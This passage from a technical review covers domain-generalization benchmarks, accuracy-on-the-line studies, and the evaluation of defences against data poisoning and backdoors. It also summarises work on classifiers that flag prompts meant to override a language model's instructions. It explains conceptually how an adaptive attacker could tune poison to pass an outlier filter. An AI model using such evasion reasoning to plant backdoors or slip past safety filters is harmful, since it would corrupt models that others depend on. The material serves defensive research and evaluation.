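DomainBed is now six years old, and its methods work on still images. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares eight specialised methods with ordinary training on six datasets: two of filmed actions, one of motor faults and three of speakers' sentiment. They tried each method on each dataset with its default settings and ten random ones, chose among these by training-domain validation, then trained the chosen settings twice more with different random seeds. In total they trained 7,402 networks.

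They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is best everywhere. The table gives average accuracy in unseen domains for ordinary training and two of the specialised methods. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another. MBCD uses a slowly changing average of the network to guide its training. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target domain, as a rough ceiling.

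| Task | Ordinary | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen | 59.8% | 63.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults at a new speed | 69.9% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new collection | 65.6% | 66.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| New kitchen, transformer networks | 56.0% | 54.9% | 56.7% | – |
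| Humans, animals or cartoons, transformer networks | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.5% | – |

The gains in the upper half of this table are more than "marginal". MOOSA beats ordinary training on all four tasks, by 4 points on the kitchen task and 8 on the motor task. MBCD beats ordinary training on the kitchen task but falls below it on the motor and sentiment tasks, so a developer could not safely pick a method by its success on another task.

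The last two rows are stronger evidence against the specialised methods. When Dong and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with transformers, MOOSA did worse than ordinary training on both tasks. The best of the four specialised methods they retested beat ordinary training by 0.7 points on the kitchen task and 1.5 on the other, which is about as much as results varied between runs. If a method's advantage disappears when the network changes, the method may have been compensating for a weakness in the old network.

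The researchers acknowledge that ten random settings may not find each method's best, but argue that this handicap applies equally to ordinary training and so cannot explain the small gains. The handicap may be larger for the specialised methods, though. If a quarter of the settings work well for ordinary training, ten tries have a 94% chance of finding one. If a new method has extra penalties to balance and only one setting in twenty works well, the chance is 40%. The comparison is fair for a developer who can try only ten settings, but it can understate what a method could achieve with more tuning.

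The benchmark also provides evidence that broader training data helps. CLIP, which was not trained on the action videos, correctly classified 91.1% of the human, animal and cartoon actions, 20 percentage points more than the best specialised method. But on the kitchen videos, the best of the five general models tested reached only 39.7%, far below ordinary training on those videos. Such models also could not accept the motors' vibration signals as input. When the motor training data came from a single speed, every method's accuracy at a distant speed fell to between 2% and 18%. Dong and colleagues suspect that much of the success with several sources comes from their wider coverage.

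### Malicious prompts from an unseen source

Language models need filters for prompts that try to extract harmful answers or override the model's instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and label the prompt malicious or benign. The training data contain 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets.

The usual test mixes all the datasets and holds out a random share. On this test, the classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on Llama 3.1 8B. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. When Fomin held out whole datasets instead, AUC fell by 8.4 points to 0.912. On three other language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

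He then tried seven standard remedies, and none came near to closing the gap:

- Giving small datasets more weight, in two ways, changed the aggregate result by −1.0 and −0.5 points.
- Balancing the types of attack changed it by −0.8, and balancing malicious with benign prompts by between −0.1 and 0.
- Adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the dataset, gained 0.4, but the effect on single datasets varied widely between runs.
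- Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset cost 1.75 points.
- Switching off features whose usefulness depended on one dataset gained 0.7, though on a different language model.

These changes appear to be in accuracy, while the gap is in AUC. The two scales are not quite the same, but the changes are small on either.

This is partly because eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a prompt's source often indicates its label. Removing all information about the source therefore also removes some information about the label. Deleting the 16 directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of malicious emails but lowered it by 34 points on a set of attacks hidden in software tools.

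The result does not rule out specialised training in general, because Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively and neither Group DRO nor IRM was among the seven. The 0.996 may also not be attainable on new datasets, since they may contain harder attacks. The result does show that training-domain validation gives a developer little basis for choosing between settings here, if they all score about 0.99 on familiar datasets.

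### Newer methods that report gains

Researchers continue to publish methods that beat ordinary training on DomainBed. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, criticise IRM and related methods for discarding features that are not stable across all domains, such as a feature that is reliable in cartoons and paintings but not in photographs. Their method, MESSI, has six small networks called experts and a router that sets how much each expert contributes for a given image. Training makes an expert's features alike only across the domains and classes that the router sends to it.

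MESSI, which uses a small pretrained transformer, averaged 66.2% on four DomainBed datasets, with settings chosen by training-domain validation. Ordinary training of the same transformer averaged 61.9%, so MESSI's gain was 4.3 points. Ordinary training of ResNet-50, the usual network for these tests, averaged 59.8%, but comparing MESSI with that result would overstate its gain because the networks differ.

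On PACS, with its four styles of image, one can take the comparison a step further:

| Model | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.8% |
| Small transformer, ordinary training | 86.2% |
| Small transformer with experts, ordinary training | 89.1% |
| The same, with MESSI's training objective | 90.9% |

The new objective accounts for 1.8 of the 7.1 points between the first row and the last, and the pretrained network and the experts account for the rest. The 1.8-point gain may well be real, since repeated runs of the last two models varied by only 0.7 and 0.3. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.5% from ordinary training of ResNet-50 on PACS, so two teams' results for the same baseline differ by about as much as the gain.

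MESSI also takes about 12 times as long to train as an ordinary ResNet-50. A faster version takes four times as long and scored 89.3%, hardly better than ordinary training with experts. But the same experiment supports the criticism of IRM-like methods. When Nguyen and colleagues made the experts' features alike across all domains, accuracy fell to 87.1%, below the version with no alignment.

### How many domains would be enough

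PACS has four domains, so a model trains on three and is tested on the fourth. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM can need more training domains than there are misleading features. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) asks more broadly, without assuming a particular training method, how many domains a developer must sample to find a model that works on nearly every other one. If the domains are hospitals, for example, the paper assumes that they are drawn at random from a large population and that at least one available model has a reasonably low error at all of them.

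The answer depends on how many combinations of success and failure across hospitals the models can produce. Let $\tau$ be an error limit, say 30%, and $\alpha$ a margin. A set of hospitals is *shattered* if, for every way of dividing it in two, some model has error below $\tau - \alpha$ at every hospital in one part and above $\tau$ at every hospital in the other. Shattering two hospitals takes four models: one that works at both, one that works at neither, one that works only at the first, and one that works only at the second. We then can't infer from a model's success at one hospital whether it will succeed at the other. The *domain shattering dimension* $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set.

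The developer picks the model whose highest error across the $n$ sampled hospitals is lowest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new hospitals where its error exceeds $\tau$ is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Dwork and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an algorithm needs about 5/0.05 = 100 hospitals when the dimension $d$ is 5 and the tolerated failure rate is 5%. With three training domains, the formula guarantees almost nothing even if $d$ is 1. Methods that succeed on a benchmark like PACS must therefore rely on some similarity between the domains that the theory does not assume.

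The same paper gives a simple example in which ordinary training selects the worse model. One model has an error of 30% in every domain. Another has no errors in half of the domains and 50% in the rest, which is no better than tossing a coin. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is only 25%. Group DRO, when its groups are the domains, selects the first because it compares models by their error in the worst domain. DomainBed's headline figure is an average over test domains, so the second model would score better on it.

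Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, drop the assumption that hospitals are drawn at random, since a remote clinic is not a random draw from the large hospitals that supply data. No method can then guarantee a low error at the clinic, so the goal is to do about as well there as the worst model that has a low error at every observed hospital. This guarantee is useful if the observed hospitals are varied, because few bad models will have a low error at all of them, but it means little if the hospitals are all alike.

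The number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to the number of hospitals $k$. If the developer also accepts models that fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the observed hospitals, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. For 1,000 hospitals and $\gamma = 1\%$, this reduces the data needed to about a tenth. In both versions, any model that passes at enough of the observed hospitals qualifies, however it was trained. This includes a model from ordinary training if its errors are low at each hospital and not just on average.

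### What a decisive test would need

Equal tuning requires equal computing time as well as an equal number of settings tried. In the time it takes to train MESSI once, a developer could train a dozen ordinary networks and keep the best, or average them. The models being compared should share a pretrained network and an architecture, so that they differ only in the training objective. The comparison should also be repeated with at least one other pretrained network, given what happened to MOOSA.

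The number of runs also matters when the differences are this small. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.2 points with three runs per method, so a 2-point gain could easily be chance. With ten runs per method, the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

The test domain should be one that nobody has used before. Researchers have been publishing results on PACS for years, and methods that did badly on it were less likely to be published. The published methods have therefore been partly selected for doing well on PACS, even if the team using them never tunes on the test domain. An organiser could collect data from a new hospital after the entrants have fixed their methods and settings, then score each method once.

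Such a test should also include shifts of known type, because each method is designed for only some types. Group DRO should beat ordinary training when the proportions of known groups change, and IRM should do so when a misleading feature's correlation with the label reverses and there are enough training domains to expose it. Neither is likely to help when a new scanner changes the images in a way that no training domain resembles. The average gain over all three cases could be near zero even if each method worked as intended.

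## Do standard tests predict accuracy under a new shift?

Even a fair comparison of training methods measures accuracy only on the domains in the benchmark. A hospital buying a model has patients who appear in no benchmark. Published scores help the hospital only if models that do well under the tested shifts also do well under untested ones.

### A second ImageNet test set

The mildest kind of shift comes from collecting new data by the same procedure, as Recht and co-authors did in 2019 when they built ImageNetV2. By then, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet test images for years. If progress had come mainly from fitting those images, the top models should have lost the most accuracy on new ones, and the ranking should have changed.

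Accuracy fell a lot for such a small change. The fine-tuned CLIP model from the earlier table, for example, lost more than nine points. But models that did better on the old images nearly always did better on the new ones too.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether the same pattern appears under larger shifts. Theory gave little reason to expect it. The classical guarantees only limit how far a model's accuracy on a source distribution $D$ can differ from its accuracy on a shifted one $D'$:

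$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where $d$ is a distance between the distributions. If the distance is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy at home could have anything from 60% to 100% elsewhere, and two models with equal accuracy at home could end up far apart.

The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression to large transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on $D$ against its accuracy on $D'$. They rescaled both axes with the probit transform, which converts an accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On these axes, the points usually fell close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

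| Source data | Shifted data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the data collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
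| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation, length of training or amount of training data only moved it along the same line. A developer facing one of these shifts could therefore choose the model with the highest accuracy on the standard test and expect it to be among the best on the shifted data.

However, models with similar scores can change rank under the shift even when $R^2$ is 0.99. Suppose most of the models have between 50% and 98% accuracy on the standard test, and random scatter around the line leaves an $R^2$ of 0.99. A model with 91% on the standard test will then do worse under the shift than one with 90% about one time in five. A model with 93% will almost never do worse than one with 90%. A hospital also can't use the line to predict its chosen model's accuracy unless someone has labelled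 data from the new distribution, because fitting the line requires it.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data, including Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images and a different split of the wildlife data. The relationship was weakest on Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides on which specialised training methods failed to beat ordinary training. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it. For the noisy CIFAR-10 images, a simple mathematical model suggests that the relationship depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the data. Nobody can yet predict from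 a new hospital's images whether the relationship will hold there.

### Wrong labels can reverse the trend

Contaminated training data can make the correlation between accuracy on standard tests and accuracy under a shift negative, so that the models that do best on the standard test do worst on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trace this to wrong labels combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer.

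A network that fits every training example must also fit the mislabelled ones. If an X-ray clearly shows pneumonia but is labelled "healthy", the network can reproduce the wrong label only by using something other than the lungs, such as the patient's posture or a pattern of grain in the image. Every memorised error makes the model a little more sensitive to such features. This does limited harm at the hospital that supplied the training images, because the features vary as they did in training and their effects mostly cancel. At a new hospital, the features may all change together, so their effects may no longer cancel.

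The paper works this out for a linear classifier. Suppose it calls an image "pneumonia" when a weighted sum of features is positive, and it uses $k$ nuisance features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. At the second hospital, each of these features moves by 0.5 on average in the direction that lowers the sum, with a standard deviation of 1. The sum then falls by $0.05k$ on average, give or take $0.1\sqrt{k}$. Consider a pneumonia image whose sum was 5 at the first hospital:

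- With 25 nuisance features, the sum falls by about 1.25, and the model is still right.
- With 100, it falls by about 5, and the model is wrong half of the time.
- With 400, it falls by about 20, and the model is almost always wrong.

In general, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the probability of error on such an image is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

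Here $\tau$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest sizes of the nuisance weights, $\gamma$ is the average movement against those weights, $\sigma$ is the spread of the movement, and $C$ is the highest sum that any image reaches before the shift. The theorem applies when $C$ is at most $\tau\gamma k$. In the example with 400 features, $\Gamma$ is about 28, so an error is practically certain.

The most restrictive assumption is that the shift moves the nuisance features against the weights. If the movements were unrelated to the weights, their effects would tend to cancel. Sanyal and colleagues reply that exact cancellation is unlikely and that a slight tilt against the weights is enough, although it would take many more nuisance features to do the same damage. The shift also pushes healthy images further towards "healthy", which is the correct label. On a test set with equal numbers of sick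 and healthy patients, accuracy would therefore fall towards 50%, not towards zero.

More data can make the problem worse. If 5% of labels are wrong, a training set of 10,000 X-rays contains 500 errors to memorise and one of 100,000 contains 5,000. In the paper's linear simulations, larger training sets always raised accuracy on the training distribution, but they lowered accuracy under shift when some labels were wrong.

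The researchers saw the same reversal in neural networks. They first trained small networks on a version of the coloured digits until the networks made no training errors. Accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy under shift rose together when few labels were wrong, but one rose as the other fell when many were. They then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images, selected so that the region of the world helped to predict the label. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive with correct labels, but negative when they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted all of them. When early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller size kept networks from fitting every wrong label, the correlation was positive again, though weaker.

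Half of the labels is far more than the 5% in the hospital example, so the satellite result shows that the reversal can happen, not that it is common. Still, a hospital with an error-prone report-reading program can't safely choose the network with the best accuracy on the hospital's own data, particularly if that network has memorised its training set. Stopping training early would make the choice safer.

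### Tests that a shortcut can pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a straight line with a positive slope is usually a sign of an unsuitable test, although it seems to suggest that misleading features rarely hurt accuracy. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data, including misleading ones, and still do well on the shifted data.

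Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. Researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss undiagnosed patients.

An example with invented numbers shows why an ordinary test might not reveal this. Suppose one model uses only the lungs and detects 80% of collapsed lungs, whether or not the patient has a tube. Another also uses the tube, and detects 98% of cases with a tube but only 60% of those without.

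| Share of collapsed lungs with a tube | Lung model finds | Tube model finds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (training hospital) | 80% | 90% |
| 70% (benchmark hospital) | 80% | 87% |
| 0% (newly arrived emergency patients) | 80% | 60% |

The tube model loses accuracy at the benchmark hospital, which differs from the training hospital, but it still beats the lung model there. It would do so anywhere that more than 53% of the cases have tubes. A developer who compared the models at the benchmark hospital would choose the tube model, which fails on new emergency patients.

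A test can expose the tube model only if the link between tube and disease reverses or becomes much weaker. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a forerunner of the 2025 paper, derives this condition. The 2025 paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on misleading features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. The team then checked widely used datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already pointed out that most research used datasets in which the look of the images changes, and few in which a correlation flips, as in the coloured digits.

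If most of the benchmark datasets contain no shift that makes shortcuts fail, a tie between ordinary training and IRM on those datasets is poor evidence about how the two compare when a shortcut does fail. It isn't evidence that IRM would do better, either. On the coloured digits, where the correlation between colour and label reverses, IRM barely beat ordinary training unless researchers used the test domain to choose the settings.

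The authors recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and look for natural events that break correlations, such as a pandemic. But a benchmark without a line may still be unsuitable. The tissue slides have no clear line, perhaps partly because models with the same in-distribution accuracy vary so much in their accuracy under the shift. Wrong training labels can also remove the line. And for a hospital where 70% of cases will always have tubes, the benchmark that favours the tube model is right about average accuracy, however well or badly that model does on patients without tubes.

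### Averages and the patients behind them

A dataset can also show accuracy on the line as a whole while containing many images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images with a method they call OODSelect:

1. Train a large and varied set of models, up to 4,200 per dataset, on the source data.
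2. Record which shifted test images each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy at home.
4. Measure the correlation on that subset again, using models that played no part in the search.

As in Meta-Sift, the search gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead of trying every subset. The table shows the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation below −0.3. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising line, and −1 a perfect falling one.)

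| Shifted test data | Examples | Largest negative subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about various groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Object photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
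| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 on all of the chest X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. For the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. Animals in that subset tended to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the images left out were more like the training data, such as one of a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

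It may seem impossible for better models to do worse on three quarters of the patients and still come out ahead. But small losses on many patients can go with large gains on a few. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A at the first hospital, and the second hospital tests both on 1,000 X-rays:

| Images | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of 770 | 554 (72%) | 539 (70%) |
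| Other 230 | 138 (60%) | 207 (90%) |
| All 1,000 | 692 (69%) | 746 (75%) |

Model B scores about five points higher overall, although it is worse for most patients. A correlation gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so a value of −0.60 could reflect losses of two points or twenty. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. That is much more alarming if the models' scores on those patients are far apart than if they are nearly equal.

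A search through 71,433 images for a negative correlation could also find one by chance. The new models in step 4 guard well against this. On the chest X-rays, the correlation weakened but stayed negative when the search and the check used different families of network. Random subsets had the same positive correlation as the full dataset, and choosing the images that looked least like the training data did not reproduce the negative correlation.

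Wrong test labels might explain part of the negative correlation. If some pneumonia images are labelled "healthy", a model that recognises 90% of such cases will score 10% on them, and one that recognises 70% will score 30%. But Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation near zero, not a negative one, on the images that models most often got wrong. Label errors are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and they could hardly affect 77% of a dataset. Still, any search for negative correlation will tend to pick out mislabelled images.

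The selected patients' common features are harder to identify. One category of pleural abnormality was present in 68% of the subset and 61% overall, a real difference, but one that would not let a doctor recognise who is at risk. For datasets without medical records, the researchers used language and vision models to describe the selected images, but the descriptions were unreliable.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a correlation can be misleading even when it helps on average in both the old place and the new one. A link between occupation and gender, for example, may hold in most of the data and still produce wrong answers for everyone who doesn't fit it. Which of the two models in the table is better depends on whether the hospital cares more about its total number of errors or about who suffers them.

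### Does the average represent its parts?

Language-model benchmarks raise the same problem, since a single score often covers questions on many subjects. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony of how well the average represents the parts. They divide a benchmark into $k$ clusters of questions that a model treats similarly. If cluster $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$, with overall accuracy $\mu$, the cluster gets the value

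$$p_i \propto w_i \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

where $b$ sets how fast the value falls with distance from the average, and the $p_i$ add up to 1. Harmony is the entropy of these values divided by its maximum, $\log k$. It is close to 1 when the clusters count about equally, and lower when a few of them dominate.

Four clusters of equal size with accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 40% have an average accuracy of 70%. The last cluster's accuracy is so far from this average that its $p_i$ is practically zero, so Harmony is $\log 3 / \log 4 \approx 0.79$.

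Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, so that no subject was over-represented. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, but it often changed significantly on those with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA, which consists of questions about medical research. A score on a benchmark with low Harmony depends partly on how many questions of each kind its makers happened to include.

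Harmony can hide large differences in accuracy between clusters. If a model gets 90% on two of the clusters and 50% on the other two, all four lie 20 points from the average of 70%, so the formula weights them equally and Harmony is exactly 1, although 70% describes none of them. Publishing the accuracy on each part next to any such summary is safer.

### When the test data are no longer new

All of this assumes that the shifted data are new to the model, which is doubtful for CLIP and other models trained on large parts of the web.

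Mayilvahanan and co-authors tested this in two studies by retraining CLIP on filtered data. In one, they removed images that closely resembled the test images, until the training set was no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's own training set is. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so near-copies of test images do not explain most of CLIP's success. In the other, they removed whole styles instead of single images. Much of CLIP's accuracy on a style depended on having trained on other images in that style, and its original training data had included many of the test domains.

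In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that standard domain benchmarks are too easy for models like CLIP. Retraining CLIP from scratch is expensive, so they tried to make the existing model forget some of what it had learned. They continued training it on ordinary captioned images while adjusting it until a classifier could no longer tell its representations of DomainNet images (photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art and doodles) from those of random noise. As a control, they trained another copy on the captioned images alone.

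| Test | Control | After forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet clip art | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average of 33 other datasets | 49.7% | 45.5% |

The drop of 12 points on sketches probably overstates how much CLIP benefited from training on sketches. A model never trained on them could still use what it had learned about shapes from other images, whereas this procedure pushes the model to treat sketches like noise. The procedure also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. But Son and colleagues found that existing methods for robust fine-tuning did significantly worse when they started from the altered model. Methods that preserve CLIP's original abilities, such as weight averaging, have less to preserve if CLIP has never trained on anything like the new domain.

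They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on the 33 datasets, each scored by how much it differs from ImageNet. Accuracy fell as the score rose, with a correlation of −0.76. The score combines how unfamiliar the images are with how unfamiliar the class names are. The correlation with accuracy was −0.10 for the images alone and −0.61 for the class names alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models struggle with new classes than that they struggle with unfamiliar-looking images.

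Smaller models have a similar problem, because nearly all of those tested on domain benchmarks were pretrained on ImageNet. When PACS holds out photographs as the "unseen" domain, these models have already trained on more than a million photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends training from scratch, or pretraining without labels, and testing on several domains. Pretraining without labels still exposes the model to photographs, though not to their classes. Training from scratch avoids this exposure, but few developers would build a model that way, so the results are less informative about the models they do use.

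### Making a score count as evidence

A high score under shift is evidence of robustness only if a model that relies on shortcuts would have scored badly. A developer can check this by training such a model on purpose. If the task is to detect collapsed lungs, she could train a model to detect chest tubes, which are used to treat them, and test it alongside the real candidates. If it scores as well as they do, the test doesn't show which models are robust. The test also needs enough untreated patients, who have no chest tube. With 200 of them, the gap between a model that finds 80% of cases and one that finds 60% is more than four standard errors. With 20, it is less than one and a half and could easily be chance.

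Anyone testing a model under a new shift also needs to know what it trained on. If the model trained on web data, searching that data for near-copies of the test images can help, but it will not reveal whether the data contains thousands of other images in the same style. Companies often don't publish their training data, either. X-rays that a hospital took after the model was finished, and never put online, avoid the problem of copies, but the model may still have trained on older images from the same type of scanner. This doesn't matter if the hospital only wants to know whether the model works there, but it does if somebody wants to claim that the model can handle scanners that are new to it.

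The results should include separate figures for groups the developer named before the test, such as children, untreated patients and people X-rayed on portable machines. OODSelect can suggest groups that nobody thought of, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend running it on every new benchmark. Its subsets need to be confirmed on new images as well as new models, because the search has already used the labels of the images it selects.

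Finally, one trained network is not enough, given how widely equally accurate networks differed on the tissue slides.

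## Do defences against poisoning hold when the attacker knows them?

An attacker can adapt to a defence, unlike a source of distribution shift such as a new hospital scanner. Someone who wants to poison a hospital's X-rays can look up the filter it uses, run the same filter, and change the poison until it passes. Tests that use only attacks older than the filter do not cover this possibility.

Suppose the filter gives every image an outlier score and removes those above 3. Poison from an attack published years ago scores about 6, so the filter removes all of it and the attack success rate falls to almost zero. An attacker who knows the cut-off would aim for a score of 2.9. Each planted image might then do less damage, and he might need more of them, but the test with the old attack gives no idea how many. In symbols, let $s(a)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against the defence. If $T$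 is the set of attacks that somebody tried and $A$ is the set of all attacks the attacker could afford, then

$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \le \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

The tested figure is only a lower bound on the risk. It can be far below the true risk, because designers tend to adjust a defence until it stops the attacks in $T$.

Researchers had already learned this from test-time attacks, which make tiny changes to an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. In 2018, Athalye and co-authors examined nine recent defences against such attacks. Seven relied on making it hard to compute which changes would help the attacker, and the team got around six of these completely and the seventh in part. Two years later, Tramèr and co-authors broke thirteen more. Most of the designers had tried attacks tailored to their defences, but designers have less reason than outsiders to keep looking for a weakness.

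In one respect, adapting to a defence is harder for a poisoner than for a test-time attacker, who can try one input after another on a trained model. A poisoner has to plant examples before training and may get only one attempt. Poisoners who know the method and have similar data can still rehearse on their own model. Each rehearsal takes a training run, so researchers also need a lot of computation to test poisoning defences against adaptive attacks.

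### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and recorded the data and attacks used in each. Over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Only nine papers measured how stealthy the attacks were, so readers of the others cannot tell whether a defence was tested against poison that was hard to notice.

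Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know the defence, but by their own count about 58% of papers considered such an attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). However, the count does not measure how hard researchers tried to break their own defences, and the papers behind most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and co-authors broke would have been included in that 58%.

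The papers also left out important results. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. About 5% gave the running time. Most didn't discuss how the defence affects a model that nobody has attacked, which is probably the usual case.

### The same defences on other data

Abad and colleagues then re-ran 16 published defences. (They sometimes give the number as 15, probably because one row of their list contains two defences.) They separately tested the three that only detect whether a model has a backdoor. The experiments covered three image collections, four networks, five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, as well as unpoisoned data. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

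On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, the method that picks out a small trusted subset, worked. It kept attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%, depending on the network. The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the model or failed to finish. Results differed on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The table gives averages over attacks and networks for five of the defences. PDB changes the training run, while NAD and AIBD repair a model after training.

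| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 34.3% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 32.0% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 55.0% | 41.4% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 17.4% | 23.1% |

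At 0.5% poison, the attack success rate against AIBD was zero, but its clean accuracy was below 4% even without poison. A network that guesses at random among 100 classes picks the attacker's class only 1% of the time, so a ruined model looks secure if the tester reports only the attack success rate. About half of the papers at AI conferences gave no clean accuracy, so their readers could not have spotted this problem.

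With Meta-Sift, the only defence that succeeded on ImageNet, the model correctly classified about one in eight clean CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a small trusted subset may contain too few images to learn from. PDB did best on MNIST and well on CIFAR-100, but did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet. A developer could not have predicted any of these results from tests on CIFAR-10.

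Abad and colleagues ran every defence in the re-run at its default settings. This is realistic for a user who does not know what attack to expect, but they accept that it probably made some defences look worse than they are. Spectral signatures, for example, removes a number of images set by an assumed limit on the amount of poison, and it cannot succeed if the true amount is far above that limit. The five attacks were also fixed in advance, so the experiments test whether defences carry over to other data and networks. The attacks' success rates are still lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

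In the same experiments, a defence based on clustering failed against BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, which succeeded 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100. A defence that stops a sophisticated attack may therefore still fail against a simple one. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy usually changed little, so a good result from a single run may be due to luck.

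### Poison designed to pass the filter

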